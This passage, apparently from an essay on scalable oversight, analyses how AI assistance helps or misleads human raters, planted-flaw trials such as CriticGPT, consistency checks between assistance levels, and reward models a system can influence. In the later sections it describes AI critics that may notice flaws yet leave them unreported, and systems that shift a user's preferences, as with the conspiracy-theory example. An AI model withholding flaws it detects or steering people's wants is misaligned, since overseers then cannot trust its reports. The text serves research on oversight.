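The second wave tested the assistant. Ten groups of about 72 people worked at the same time, one without help and nine each with a different version of the assistant. Nobody took part in more than one group. The researchers reported results for the 280 uncertain sentences, where people already did better than the AI and bad advice could do the most harm.

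The analysis follows a plan that Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, had outlined in a talk the year before the results came out. The researchers split the sentences by whether the AI's verdict matched the gold label and compared assisted with unassisted raters in each part:

- help when right = assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy, on sentences the AI got right;
- harm when wrong = unassisted accuracy − assisted accuracy, on sentences the AI got wrong.

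If the AI is right on a share p of the sentences, the overall effect of the assistance is

gain = p × help − (1 − p) × harm.

This study measures over-reliance as harm when wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the usual definition, which counts every acceptance of a wrong AI output, whether or not the person would have made the mistake anyway. Raters who saw only searches and evidence gave the wrong verdict on 36% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, but people working alone were wrong on 38.5% of the same sentences. A simple count of shared errors would make the 36% look like heavy over-reliance.

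These are still net figures, which can understate drift because corrections may cancel it out within each part. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) uses a finer count in a legal setting, where reviewers check whether a request for a ruling against an absent defendant meets each requirement. It counts the instances in which assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the same case right. These were few but occurred across the requirements, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed them. Because the two groups were made up of different people, some of these instances will reflect ordinary human inconsistency, so this method can overstate drift.

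### What each version did

Eight versions showed some part of the assistant's output, and the ninth showed two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences with the two most informative versions. The figure marked "about" isn't in the study but follows from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | AI right (about 169 sentences) | AI wrong (about 111) | All 280 |
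|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Searches and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Searches, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing the reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right, by almost 15 points, but hurt them by about 16 points when it was wrong. These effects nearly canceled out, and the small overall gain could have been due to chance. Adding the confidence score did not change this pattern. Wrong verdicts also hurt raters significantly when shown with a confidence score but no reasoning (p = 0.042). Wrong verdicts shown alone did less harm, and the effect was just short of significant.

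Only the version that showed just searches and evidence helped raters when the AI was right without doing measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the sources may still be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. For example, if the model finds the right figure for vitamin C but misreads it, a rater who sees only the quotation can still read it correctly.

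Showing raters only the searches neither helped nor hurt. The same was true of showing them two opposed arguments, which left them right on 64.9% of the sentences, slightly less often than people working alone. By contrast, in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both answers helped people on the questions the model got wrong. The DeepMind researchers point out that they hadn't trained their model to argue both sides, and that this version had twice as much text as the next longest. The raters may have ignored it.

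The harm from showing verdicts is better supported than the benefit of showing evidence alone. The harm was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and it recurred in a separate group offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for scoring at least 80%. It occurred even though every assisted group had seen repeated warnings that the assistant could be misleading. The benefit of evidence alone had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine versions tested. If none of the versions had any effect, the chance that at least one would differ this much from the unassisted group is about 19%, treating the nine tests as independent. The claim that evidence did no harm is also imprecise. A rough calculation from the number of ratings suggests that the true effect on the sentences the AI got wrong could be anywhere from a 4-point loss to a 9-point gain.

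#### Why overall accuracy can favor the riskier version

The AI was right on 60.5% of these 280 sentences. If the help and harm in the table stayed the same as the AI improved, showing reasoning and verdicts would raise raters' accuracy more than showing evidence alone once the AI was right on about 74% of sentences. At 87.7%, the AI's accuracy on the whole set, reasoning and verdicts would raise raters' accuracy by about 11 points and evidence alone by about 7. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would then choose the version that misleads raters more often when the AI is wrong.

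Raters probably wouldn't behave exactly the same on easier sentences, so these figures only illustrate the problem. But the study found that some other versions did better than evidence alone where the AI was more confident. The researchers tried using one version for sentences where the AI was uncertain and another where it was moderately confident. This didn't beat using a single version, probably because the AI alone still did better than any assisted group where it was confident.

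### When the unassisted raters improved

To see whether the evidence version would raise the combined accuracy, the researchers ran it again with more raters so they could take majority votes. Combining the AI's confident ratings with evidence-assisted majorities gave the right answer on 91.3% of all sentences, against 89.3% with unassisted majorities. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the difference. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave, when the task was new to the raters, while the assisted ratings were collected later and anyone from earlier waves could return.

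A third wave supports this explanation. The researchers drew four groups, averaging 471 people each, from the same pool of raters and ran them at the same time. Individuals working alone were now right on 82.7% of the whole set, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unassisted accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave and slightly above what raters with evidence had achieved then. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. With majority votes, routing reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with evidence, so the earlier 2-point advantage had shrunk to 0.2 points.

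The most leading version, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). An evaluator who had kept the second wave's unassisted score of 67.3% as the baseline would have reported a gain of 2.7 points. The assistant hadn't changed, but people who are more accurate on their own can lose more by following an AI that is wrong on two sentences in five.

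So the unassisted group needs to be measured again whenever the assisted group is, with raters who have the same amount of practice. Better raters can also make the assistance look worse even when no time has passed. Among unassisted raters in the second wave, offering a bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. With the bonus, evidence added only 3.5 points overall, too little to distinguish from chance.

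The baseline can also fall. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles in three phases, with the option of asking an AI for help in the second and no help in the third. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so the slower solvers may have been the ones who did. Still, if heavy use of an assistant erodes raters' skill, their unassisted scores will drop, and the same assistance will appear to help more. A related problem can't be ruled out in DeepMind's third wave, because its unassisted raters came from a pool that included people who had worked with the assistant before.

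One way to detect both changes is to compare the unassisted accuracy of two groups of raters. The first regularly works without help, and the second normally uses the assistant but rates a sample of sentences without it. If the second group's unassisted accuracy falls behind the first's, the assistance is probably weakening the skill that the evaluator uses as a reference. If unassisted accuracy rises in both groups, the raters may be improving with practice.

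#### Two ways to spoil the comparison

How researchers process the unassisted group's answers can also make a comparison misleading. Shi and colleagues report catching two such mistakes in their own 2026 data before publishing. Older unassisted ratings had slipped into one dataset, so each question had 7.26 unassisted answers on average but only about 3.15 assisted ones. Majority votes are more accurate in larger groups. If each person is right 70% of the time and people err independently, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of seven about 87%. The extra voters made unassisted people look more accurate than they were and reversed the apparent effect of the assistance. The DeepMind team avoided this problem by using the same number of ratings per sentence when it compared majority votes from different waves.

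The other mistake made the assistance look better than it was. In a dataset with four true-or-false questions per item, a program discarded answers that didn't follow a strict format. It discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers but only 0.08% of the assisted ones, because assisted raters filled in a form that enforced the format. This accounted for most of the apparent advantage of one form of assistance on that dataset.

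### What the 2026 follow-ups found

Jain later led two broader studies, and both found it much harder to benefit from routing. Xu and colleagues tested routing on questions from several fields, including science, long stories and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of them and human majorities on 49.9%. Routing reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish the 0.4-point gain over the model alone from zero. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify them. On the deception questions, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

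Routing had more room to improve accuracy in the later study by Shi and colleagues. People were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so a perfect router would have raised accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which favors routing. Even so, routed accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the model alone or people alone, whichever was better.

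Raters still over-relied on the model's advice when they were sent only the questions it was uncertain about. On questions that the model got wrong, the combined answers were 7.2 points less accurate when raters had seen its candidate answers than when they had worked unassisted.

The researchers had shown the candidate answers in random order and without the model's confidence, hoping this would help raters notice when the model's favorite was wrong. When it was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of spotting lies and 16% on a test of comparing replies. The explanations that came with each candidate may have been as persuasive as the verdicts in the DeepMind study.

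Neither follow-up tested the version that had done best, which showed evidence without a verdict. Shi and colleagues call this approach a promising starting point, along with asking people for their own answer before showing them advice. Their assistants could not search the web, so they had no sources to show. The finding that evidence helps raters without misleading them therefore comes from one task, one assistant and one wave of raters, and the next wave did not reproduce the benefit.

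### Where the measurement is weakest

Measuring over-reliance this way depends on knowing which of the AI's verdicts are wrong, and the gold labels used to decide that also come from people. Mistakes in the labels do the most damage among the AI's recorded errors. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, or about 38 sentences. An AI that is right 88% of the time would be right on about 34 of those but marked wrong, which would account for about a seventh of its 236 recorded errors. Raters who correctly agreed with the AI on these sentences would appear to be over-relying on it. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate, but as AI systems improve, label mistakes will make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

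The split also considers only the AI's final verdict on the sentence, although the steps before it can be right or wrong independently, a limitation that Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the evidence was sound on half of the 111 sentences that the AI got wrong and raised raters' accuracy there by 15 points, but was misleading on the other half and lowered it by 10. The average would be a gain of 2.5 points, the same as the study reported, and it would hide substantial drift. Scoring the evidence separately would reveal this, but someone would have to check every quotation in its original context. Checking only that each quotation is genuine would not be enough, because an assistant can quote accurately and still mislead by leaving out the page that contradicts its claim.

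The participants were crowdworkers, and the benefit shrank for practiced raters, which suggests that experts might gain even less. Success at fact-checking also doesn't show that the method would work for other kinds of judgment. Three fact-checkers can agree on a gold label for a sentence about vitamin C, and an assistant can easily show the sources behind a verdict without showing the verdict. If a rater has to decide which of two replies is kinder to a grieving user, there may be no gold label to split the results by, and an assistant that highlights a cold phrase in one reply has already given its opinion.

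## Planted errors as a test of assisted evaluators

A gold label is only as reliable as the people who produced it, but an evaluator who plants an error already knows what is wrong. The evaluator can add the error to an AI system's output, show the output to people with and without AI assistance, and compare how many find it. In his 2023 talk, Leike described a randomized trial based on this idea, credited it to his colleague William Saunders, and said it was the one thing his audience should remember.

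### How the trial works

Leike wanted to test assistance on tasks that come from the real world, are too hard for people to judge alone, and have a known right verdict. These requirements conflict, because if people can't judge a task, it is unclear who could supply the verdict. The trial gets around this by making the verdict known in advance:

1. The evaluator takes a real request and an AI system's response to it, such as an answer that ChatGPT gave a user.
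2. A person or an AI model alters the response to introduce a subtle flaw. One of the two versions is now worse, because somebody made it worse.
3. Each participant sees only one version, chosen at random. Some participants have an assistant and others work alone.
4. Participants say whether they have the original or the flawed version or, in a stricter form of the test, name the flaw.

Planting errors doesn't require an expert who is better than the AI. Sandwiching needs such experts as final judges, which is why Leike considered it less general. A programmer who couldn't check a long simulation from start to finish can still reverse a sign in one equation and know that the result is now wrong. But the programmer has to understand that change. In a field that nobody understands well, a change meant as a flaw might be harmless.

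The originals matter because they may contain flaws of their own, and because an assistant that objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Let F be the share of originals that participants reject and R the share of altered versions they reject. If they notice the planted flaw with probability d, independently of anything else they object to, then

R = F + (1 − F) × d, so d = (R − F) / (1 − F).

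Suppose people working alone reject 30% of originals and 65% of altered versions. The planted flaw adds 35 points of rejections out of the 70% they would otherwise accept, so they notice it 35/70 = 50% of the time. With an assistant, they reject 50% of originals and 75% of altered versions, so they notice it 25/50 = 50% of the time. The assistant made them reject more altered versions without making them better at finding the planted flaw.

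### Misleading summaries in 2022

Saunders had already worked on an experiment of this kind for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI researchers trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text and to write critiques of such summaries. In one example, the king in a story was a Minecraft character, but a summary said the story was set in a medieval kingdom. The critique objected that the setting was a video game.

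Labelers received a passage of about 1,500 to 3,000 words with a summary, and wrote down every flaw they could think of. Some also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt or edit. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, and from people who deliberately hid a flaw.

Labelers found about 50% more flaws with the model's critiques, but this count alone proves little, because a person who reads eight critiques may accept some that are wrong. The people who wrote the misleading summaries therefore recorded the flaw they intended and later checked whether labelers had found it. Labelers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The paper's introduction describes this as 50% more often, although the two figures imply an increase of about two thirds. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the data fit either description. Even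 with help, labelers missed more than half of the intended flaws.

The study also found signs that models may detect flaws that their critiques leave out. The researchers had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they picked the answer the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, people judged how serious the criticism was, and the researchers picked the answer with the milder critique. If the critiques covered every flaw the model could detect, both methods should work about equally well. On summaries, the model's ratings picked better answers than its critiques did, and the gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. The result was similar on a logic puzzle but reversed on addition and reading comprehension.

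Saunders and colleagues were cautious about interpreting the gap, since the model might, for example, recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that this person makes more mistakes, without seeing any particular flaw. But if an assistant does notice flaws and leaves them out of its critique, the trial records each one as a miss, just as if the assistant hadn't noticed it. An evaluator could look for this by separately asking the assistant how likely the altered version is to be flawed and comparing its answer with the critique it gave the labeler.

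### Inserted bugs and CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI used planted flaws on a larger scale, for training as well as testing. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors could try their bugs on an AI critic, and the researchers asked them to use ones that it missed in at least one of three attempts. Most of the training data for CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, came from this procedure. The researchers kept some of the altered code for testing.

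The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write critiques caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the reviewers writing shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They also estimated, by simple extrapolation, that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT at this task.

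CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. In one task, a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "safedir". ChatGPT's code just checked whether the path started with that name, so a folder with a similar name would also pass. CriticGPT caught this, but it also flagged that the program could only read files, though the task seemed to require nothing more. Invented bugs and trivial complaints were much more common in the models' critiques than in people's, though CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT.

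Teams of people and CriticGPT did better on this measure. Contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, often deleted some of its comments, and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than people produced alone. Other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to unassisted ones in about 60% of comparisons. OpenAI's post announcing the results, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that raters sometimes drifted, labeling answers wrongly after reading about an invented bug.

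Reducing invented bugs also lowers the chance of catching the real bug, because critiques that make more claims are more likely to include it. The researchers could adjust this balance by having the model write several critiques and giving a bonus to longer ones. They didn't know which setting was best for training, because finding out would take a separate round of data collection and training for each one.

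Finding more bugs also doesn't guarantee better judgments. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose the working program from a pair of solutions to a hard programming problem, without running the code. An early critic didn't significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspected that it missed the bugs because it had only one attempt at each critique, whereas they had sampled many attempts from the model to get working solutions to such hard problems.

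OpenAI's later work gave up on CriticGPT as a practical tool. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wrote that it had been designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. Its successor can search a whole code base and run programs, and its developers accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. They weigh a comment by

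P(correct) × (harm avoided) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (harm of a false alarm).

If a bug would take ten hours to repair later, checking a comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour, a comment is worth making only if it has at least a roughly 14% chance of being right. For automatic checks during training, the team instead tolerates oversensitivity. An assistant for human raters falls between these cases because its false alarms affect both the rater and the training data.

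The team also measured how many previously confirmed bugs the reviewer found with different amounts of computation. When computation was limited, its performance fell more on code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than on human-written code. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so the reviewer may be worse at finding the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Like tests based on planted flaws, this test couldn't score new problems that the reviewer reported.

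### Finding the flaw and explaining it

A participant can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. To test for this, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) provides five groups of questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the language Lojban, with long solutions that experts checked. The collection marks which solutions are flawed and in most cases describes the flaw. Models made some of the errors unprompted, including all those in the medical exam questions. Experts wrote other errors themselves, or reviewed and sometimes rewrote flaws that a model had introduced on request.

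The researchers tested eight models, released up to spring 2025, on judging whether a solution was correct and on identifying the same error as the experts. The table gives the best model's result on each task, with F1 scores for the first and an expert comparison for the second.

| Material | Model: verdict | Model: right error | Experts: right error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
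| Arguments about whether code is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on code for wrong reasons | not scored | 40% | 26% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |

The comparison with experts is rough. For example, a single clinician set the medical baseline, while a majority of three set the surgical one on a small sample. But the results show that models can judge solutions well without being equally good at explaining their judgments. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but was worse at locating the error. A trial that records only whether people accept or reject an output would miss this difference.

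The arguments with right verdicts and wrong reasons were the hardest material. Human programmers identified the recorded error only about a quarter of the time, perhaps because the experts themselves disagree about what counts as the error. Planted flaws can have the same problem, since someone who plants a flaw knows it exists but may still disagree with a competent reader about where the reasoning first goes wrong. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed version of each science solution, it agreed with the solutions' authors about the first error 79% of the time.

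These results describe models working alone. Recchia and colleagues did not use the collection to compare people with and without assistance, so it doesn't yet show whether help leads to corrections or drift. They suggest using it to test assistance with a weaker model as the judge, and to check whether assistants give more flawed arguments as questions get harder for the judge. Tests on easier questions could hide that trend.

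### Detecting the edit instead of the flaw

An audience member at Leike's talk objected that altering a response might change its statistics, so that participants or their assistants could spot the edit without finding the flaw. Leike agreed that such clues could be hard to remove. If a model writes the flaws, an assistant based on the same model might recognize them as the kind of thing it would write when asked for a flaw. He still wanted the model planting the flaws to be as capable as the assistant, so that the assistant could understand every flaw it had to find.

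Requiring participants to name the flaw removes much of the problem, since a participant can notice that a sentence is unnatural without knowing what is wrong with it. McAleese and colleagues also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, so the edits left no obvious trace. Larger models did better, but they may have been detecting the bugs rather than signs of editing. These detectors were a poor guide to what the critics could do. On the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

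A cleaner test would include a third version of each response, with a similar number of words changed but no mistake introduced. If assisted participants reject 10% of originals, 25% of harmlessly edited responses and 60% of flawed ones, then 15 of the 50 percentage points between originals and flawed responses are due to traces of editing.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the mistakes AI systems make by themselves. When Leike presented the 2022 results, an audience member asked whether the deliberately hidden flaws were less subtle than those in the model's summaries, and he conceded that people sometimes introduce flaws that aren't hard to find. In the code study, by contrast, human reviewers found inserted bugs harder to catch than naturally occurring ones, and contractors rated the inserted bugs as more severe. But the natural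 bugs were ones that a rater had already caught, so the study left out the hardest ones, which no one had noticed.

Filtering planted flaws can leave the ones that are harder to find. Leike suggested discarding every flaw that people find unaided, and McAleese and colleagues had contractors test their planted flaws against a critic. But discarding the flaws that people find alone lowers the unassisted score and makes any assistant look more useful, while selecting flaws that one critic misses puts that critic at a disadvantage.

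Training on planted flaws further distorts the test. CriticGPT's critiques beat people's in over 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs but in only 63% on natural ones. The version that didn't search for longer critiques learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. An assistant can thus improve on the test while paying less attention to other problems. Both kinds of bug were also mostly local, and the study didn't cover mistakes spread across many lines of a program. McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant flaws closer to an AI system's natural mistakes, which would make the types of error more realistic but would bring back the problem of recognizable edits.

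People who know they are in a trial may also check more carefully than usual, particularly if half the outputs are flawed. Mixing a few altered outputs into a rater's ordinary work can reduce this effect. Results from planted errors are better for comparing two forms of assistance than for estimating how many natural mistakes people miss.

### Help that only finds fault

Critiques list faults, so they tend to lower ratings. In the 2022 study, labelers found fault with 54% of the model's summaries when working alone and 78% with help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The drop could reflect corrections, since the summaries did contain flaws that people had missed, but it could also include drift, since a person who reads a list of complaints may mark down a good summary. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that, without a reference, a misleading critique of a good answer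 may look the same as a fair critique of a poor one.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for labelers working alone. Assisted labelers averaged 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, compared with 0.62 without assistance, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Most of the extra criticism was therefore valid, but if raters lower their scores for both kinds, assistance produces drift along with corrections.

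A result from the CriticGPT study has the same ambiguity. CriticGPT reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This difference doesn't measure how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had found something to criticize, and the contractors had just read its complaint.

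Lower ratings matter less when raters compare two answers, because only the difference counts. If help lowers both ratings by 0.7 points, the difference stays the same. If it lowers ratings of long answers by one point and short ones by half a point, because long answers offer more to criticize, raters will start to prefer short answers. A planted-flaw trial that uses answers of only one length won't detect this.

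The trial can also test for the opposite error. Leike noted that an alteration can also fix a problem. An evaluator could repair a known flaw in a response and check whether assisted participants rate the repaired version higher. For code, the evaluator could also include programs that have passed a thorough set of tests and count how often assistance leads participants to reject them.

### A travel plan that breaks a stated wish

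Most of these flaws are errors of fact or logic, which nearly any user would want an evaluator to find. A planted flaw can reveal drift from a particular user's intent only if it breaks something that user asked for.

Suppose a user asks an AI system for a week in Portugal by train and says that no train should leave before 10 a.m., because her father needs slow mornings. The system produces a plan that meets this condition. An evaluator makes two altered versions. One sends the travelers to a museum on a day when it is closed. The other moves the train on the fourth day to 7:40, which is a real departure and leaves more time in the next city. The raters have an assistant that checks opening hours, prices and timetables. Imagine that the trial gives these results:

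| Planted flaw | Found without help | Found with help |
|---|---|---|
| Museum closed that day | 40% | 80% |
| Train leaves at 7:40 | 60% | 35% |

An evaluator who planted only the closed museum would report a 40-point improvement in detection. But detection of the early train falls from 60% to 35%, because the same assistant draws attention away from the user's request. Its report confirms that the 7:40 train exists and runs on time, and raters who read this are less likely to ask whether the user wanted it. Averaging the two flaws would hide this loss, since overall detection rises from 50% to 57.5%. By the formula used for spot checks, a trial needs only about 60 raters in each group to detect the fall.

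The evaluator should also ask the user whether the early train spoils the plan. She may be happy to leave early once to avoid a long wait at a station, in which case the raters who accepted the 7:40 train understood her better than the evaluator did. Her answer then serves as the reference, and she has to give it before seeing the assistant's report.

The method has no such reference for the user's unstated wishes. If the assistant favors plans with many sights, raters may come to prefer five stops a day to two. The user might have disliked that pace, but she said nothing about it, so neither plan breaks her instructions and the evaluator has no flaw to plant. An evaluator could ask her about pace beforehand, but would first have to realize that the assistant might change raters' minds about it.

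## Consistency rules between levels of assistance

Under a consistency rule, judgments of the same output made with more help should agree with those made with less, wherever the less-assisted judges are competent. Suppose most people can easily tell which of two short emails is politer. If people who first read an assistant's analysis pick the other email, one of the two verdicts is wrong, and the evaluator has a reason to look closer. Unlike a planted flaw, which tests only for errors the evaluator thought of in advance, this check doesn't require a known flaw.

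### The rule as a check and as a penalty

Let

- Jₖ(x) be the judgment of output x at level k, where level 0 means no help,
- Cⱼ be the set of outputs that people at level j judge competently,
- d(j, k) be the share of outputs in Cⱼ on which Jⱼ and Jₖ differ.

The check is then

flag level k if d(j, k) > τ for any lower level j,

where τ is a threshold that the evaluator chooses. If unassisted and level-1 raters differ on 30 of 500 easy outputs, d(0, 1) is 6%, and a threshold of 5% flags the first assistant. The threshold has to leave room for ordinary inconsistency between people, so it can be low only where unassisted raters rarely disagree with one another. Evaluators also can't find out who is competent by asking the raters, who may be confident and wrong. They need a sample of outputs with gold labels for that.

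Developers can also build the rule into training. They add a term to the loss that trains the reward model on level-k judgments:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × average of (Pₖ − P₀)² over the pairs of answers in C₀.

Pₖ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers the first answer of a pair, P₀ is the share of unassisted raters who prefer it, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes a difference between the two. Suppose 90% of unassisted raters prefer the first answer but an assisted rater chose the second. Without the penalty, training on this pair alone would push Pₖ towards 0. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when Pₖ is about 24%. With λ = 4, it is lowest at about 59%, so the reward model favors the answer that the assisted rater rejected.

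When two levels of assistance disagree, the check leaves a person to find out why, while the penalty moves the reward model towards the unassisted raters before anyone has investigated the cause.

### How small differences add up

The cheapest way to apply the check is to compare each level with the one below it, since developers already have both sets of judgments. But this can miss large changes. Disagreement rates on the same set of outputs obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour. If each of five levels differs from the one below on 4% of outputs, then

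d(0, 5) ≤ d(0, 1) + d(1, 2) + d(2, 3) + d(3, 4) + d(4, 5) = 5 × 4% = 20%.

If the level-5 verdict on an output differs from the unassisted one, the verdict must have changed at at least one of the five steps. Each step changes 4% of the verdicts, so all five together can change at most 20%.

If each of five steps changes 4% of outputs, the total change reaches 20% when every step changes different outputs, and it can be as low as zero when later steps undo earlier ones. If every step flips a random 4% of yes/no verdicts, the total is about 17%. The total tends toward the upper end when the steps drift in the same direction. For example, if each assistant makes raters slightly more favorable to long answers, each level changes new verdicts and reverses almost none of the earlier changes. An evaluator who allows up to 5% change per step would approve all five steps.

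Comparing every level directly with level 0 prevents this. If each level differs from level 0 on at most 5% of outputs, any two levels differ on at most 10%, however many levels there are.

The direct comparison works only on outputs that people can judge alone, so, like spot checks on easy cases, it misses drift on harder ones. For those, the best available reference is the lowest level of assistance at which people can judge competently. If people need two assistants to judge a large code base, evaluators can compare levels 3, 4 and 5 with level 2, but they can't tell how far level 2 itself has drifted. Levels 0 to 5 give 15 pairs to compare, each on the outputs that people can judge at the lower level.

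### Corrections also break the rule

A comparison with level 0 counts every change, including the improvements. For yes/no judgments, the disagreement rate is the sum of corrections and drift. Let e₀ be the share of outputs in C₀ that unassisted raters get wrong. Help can't correct more mistakes than people make, so

drift ≥ d(0, k) − e₀.

Suppose unassisted raters are wrong on 5% of easy outputs. An assistant that corrects every mistake and misleads nobody produces a disagreement rate of 5%, and so does one that corrects nothing and misleads raters on 5% of outputs. A threshold of 4% flags both assistants, and a threshold of 6% passes both. Only a disagreement rate above 5% shows by itself that the assistant misled raters. At 12%, for example, corrections account for at most 5 points, so raters must have been misled on at least 7% of outputs.

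Below that point, someone such as an expert or a user with more time has to settle the disagreements. If the raters disagree on 5% of 1,000 outputs, that person reviews 50 cases instead of 1,000. The penalty has no such step, so it teaches the reward model to repeat the unassisted raters' mistakes. Developers could reduce the damage by removing a pair from the penalty once the expert or user has sided with the assisted raters.

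A similar problem arises when an AI system changes what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard mathematical model of decision-making in reinforcement learning to cover this case. Their model has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of situations that can occur.
- Θ is the set of states of mind that the person can be in, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
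- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind, given the current ones and the AI's action.
- R_θ is the score that the person would give each step while in state of mind θ.

In the standard model, a single reward function scores everything. Here the same action can get different scores depending on the person's state of mind, which the AI can influence. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

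Their main example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first exposure scores −100. But exposure turns him into a believer, and believers score each further exposure +100. The designers must decide whose scores to add up:

real-time reward = Σ R_θₜ(step t), where Bob scores each step in his state of mind at the time;

initial reward = Σ R_θ₀(step t), where Bob's original state of mind scores every step.

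Under the real-time sum, the best strategy over more than two steps is to make Bob a believer and keep him one. After ten steps the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The initial sum protects Bob if he starts out as a skeptic, but if he already believes the theories, it rewards the system for showing them forever, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot trained on a man's initial preferences encourages unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question.

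Levels of assistance create a similar choice. If only people who have seen the help judge the result, their scores resemble the real-time sum, because the help may have changed their standards. Tying every level to level 0 resembles the initial sum and carries the same risk of lock-in. If a user has never noticed that a news summary leaves out one side of a dispute, a strict penalty for departing from level 0 would keep the reward model from learning to lower the summary's score after an assistant points out the omission.

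Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and found flaws in all of them. Some encouraged unwanted influence, and others were so cautious that they would often have the AI do nothing. Carroll and colleagues also note that changing the story in Bob's example, while keeping all the numbers the same, can make the same influence look desirable. The disagreement rate between two levels has a similar limitation, since a rate of 5% could mean that the help misled people or that it taught them something.

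### Feedback that the learner can't steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) precisely defines feedback that a system cannot manipulate. The paper considers an agent that learns its goals while acting. If the agent can influence which goals it learns, it has a reason to steer towards ones that are easy to achieve.

Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1, and whichever career the parent names becomes the child's goal. A learning process ρ gives P(R | h, ρ), the probability of each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η that assigns reward functions to possible worlds μ, such that

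P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h).

P(μ | h) is the probability of being in world μ, given what has happened so far. Facts about the world already determine the right goal, and the agent's actions can only help it learn those facts. The child's question works this way if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same answer.

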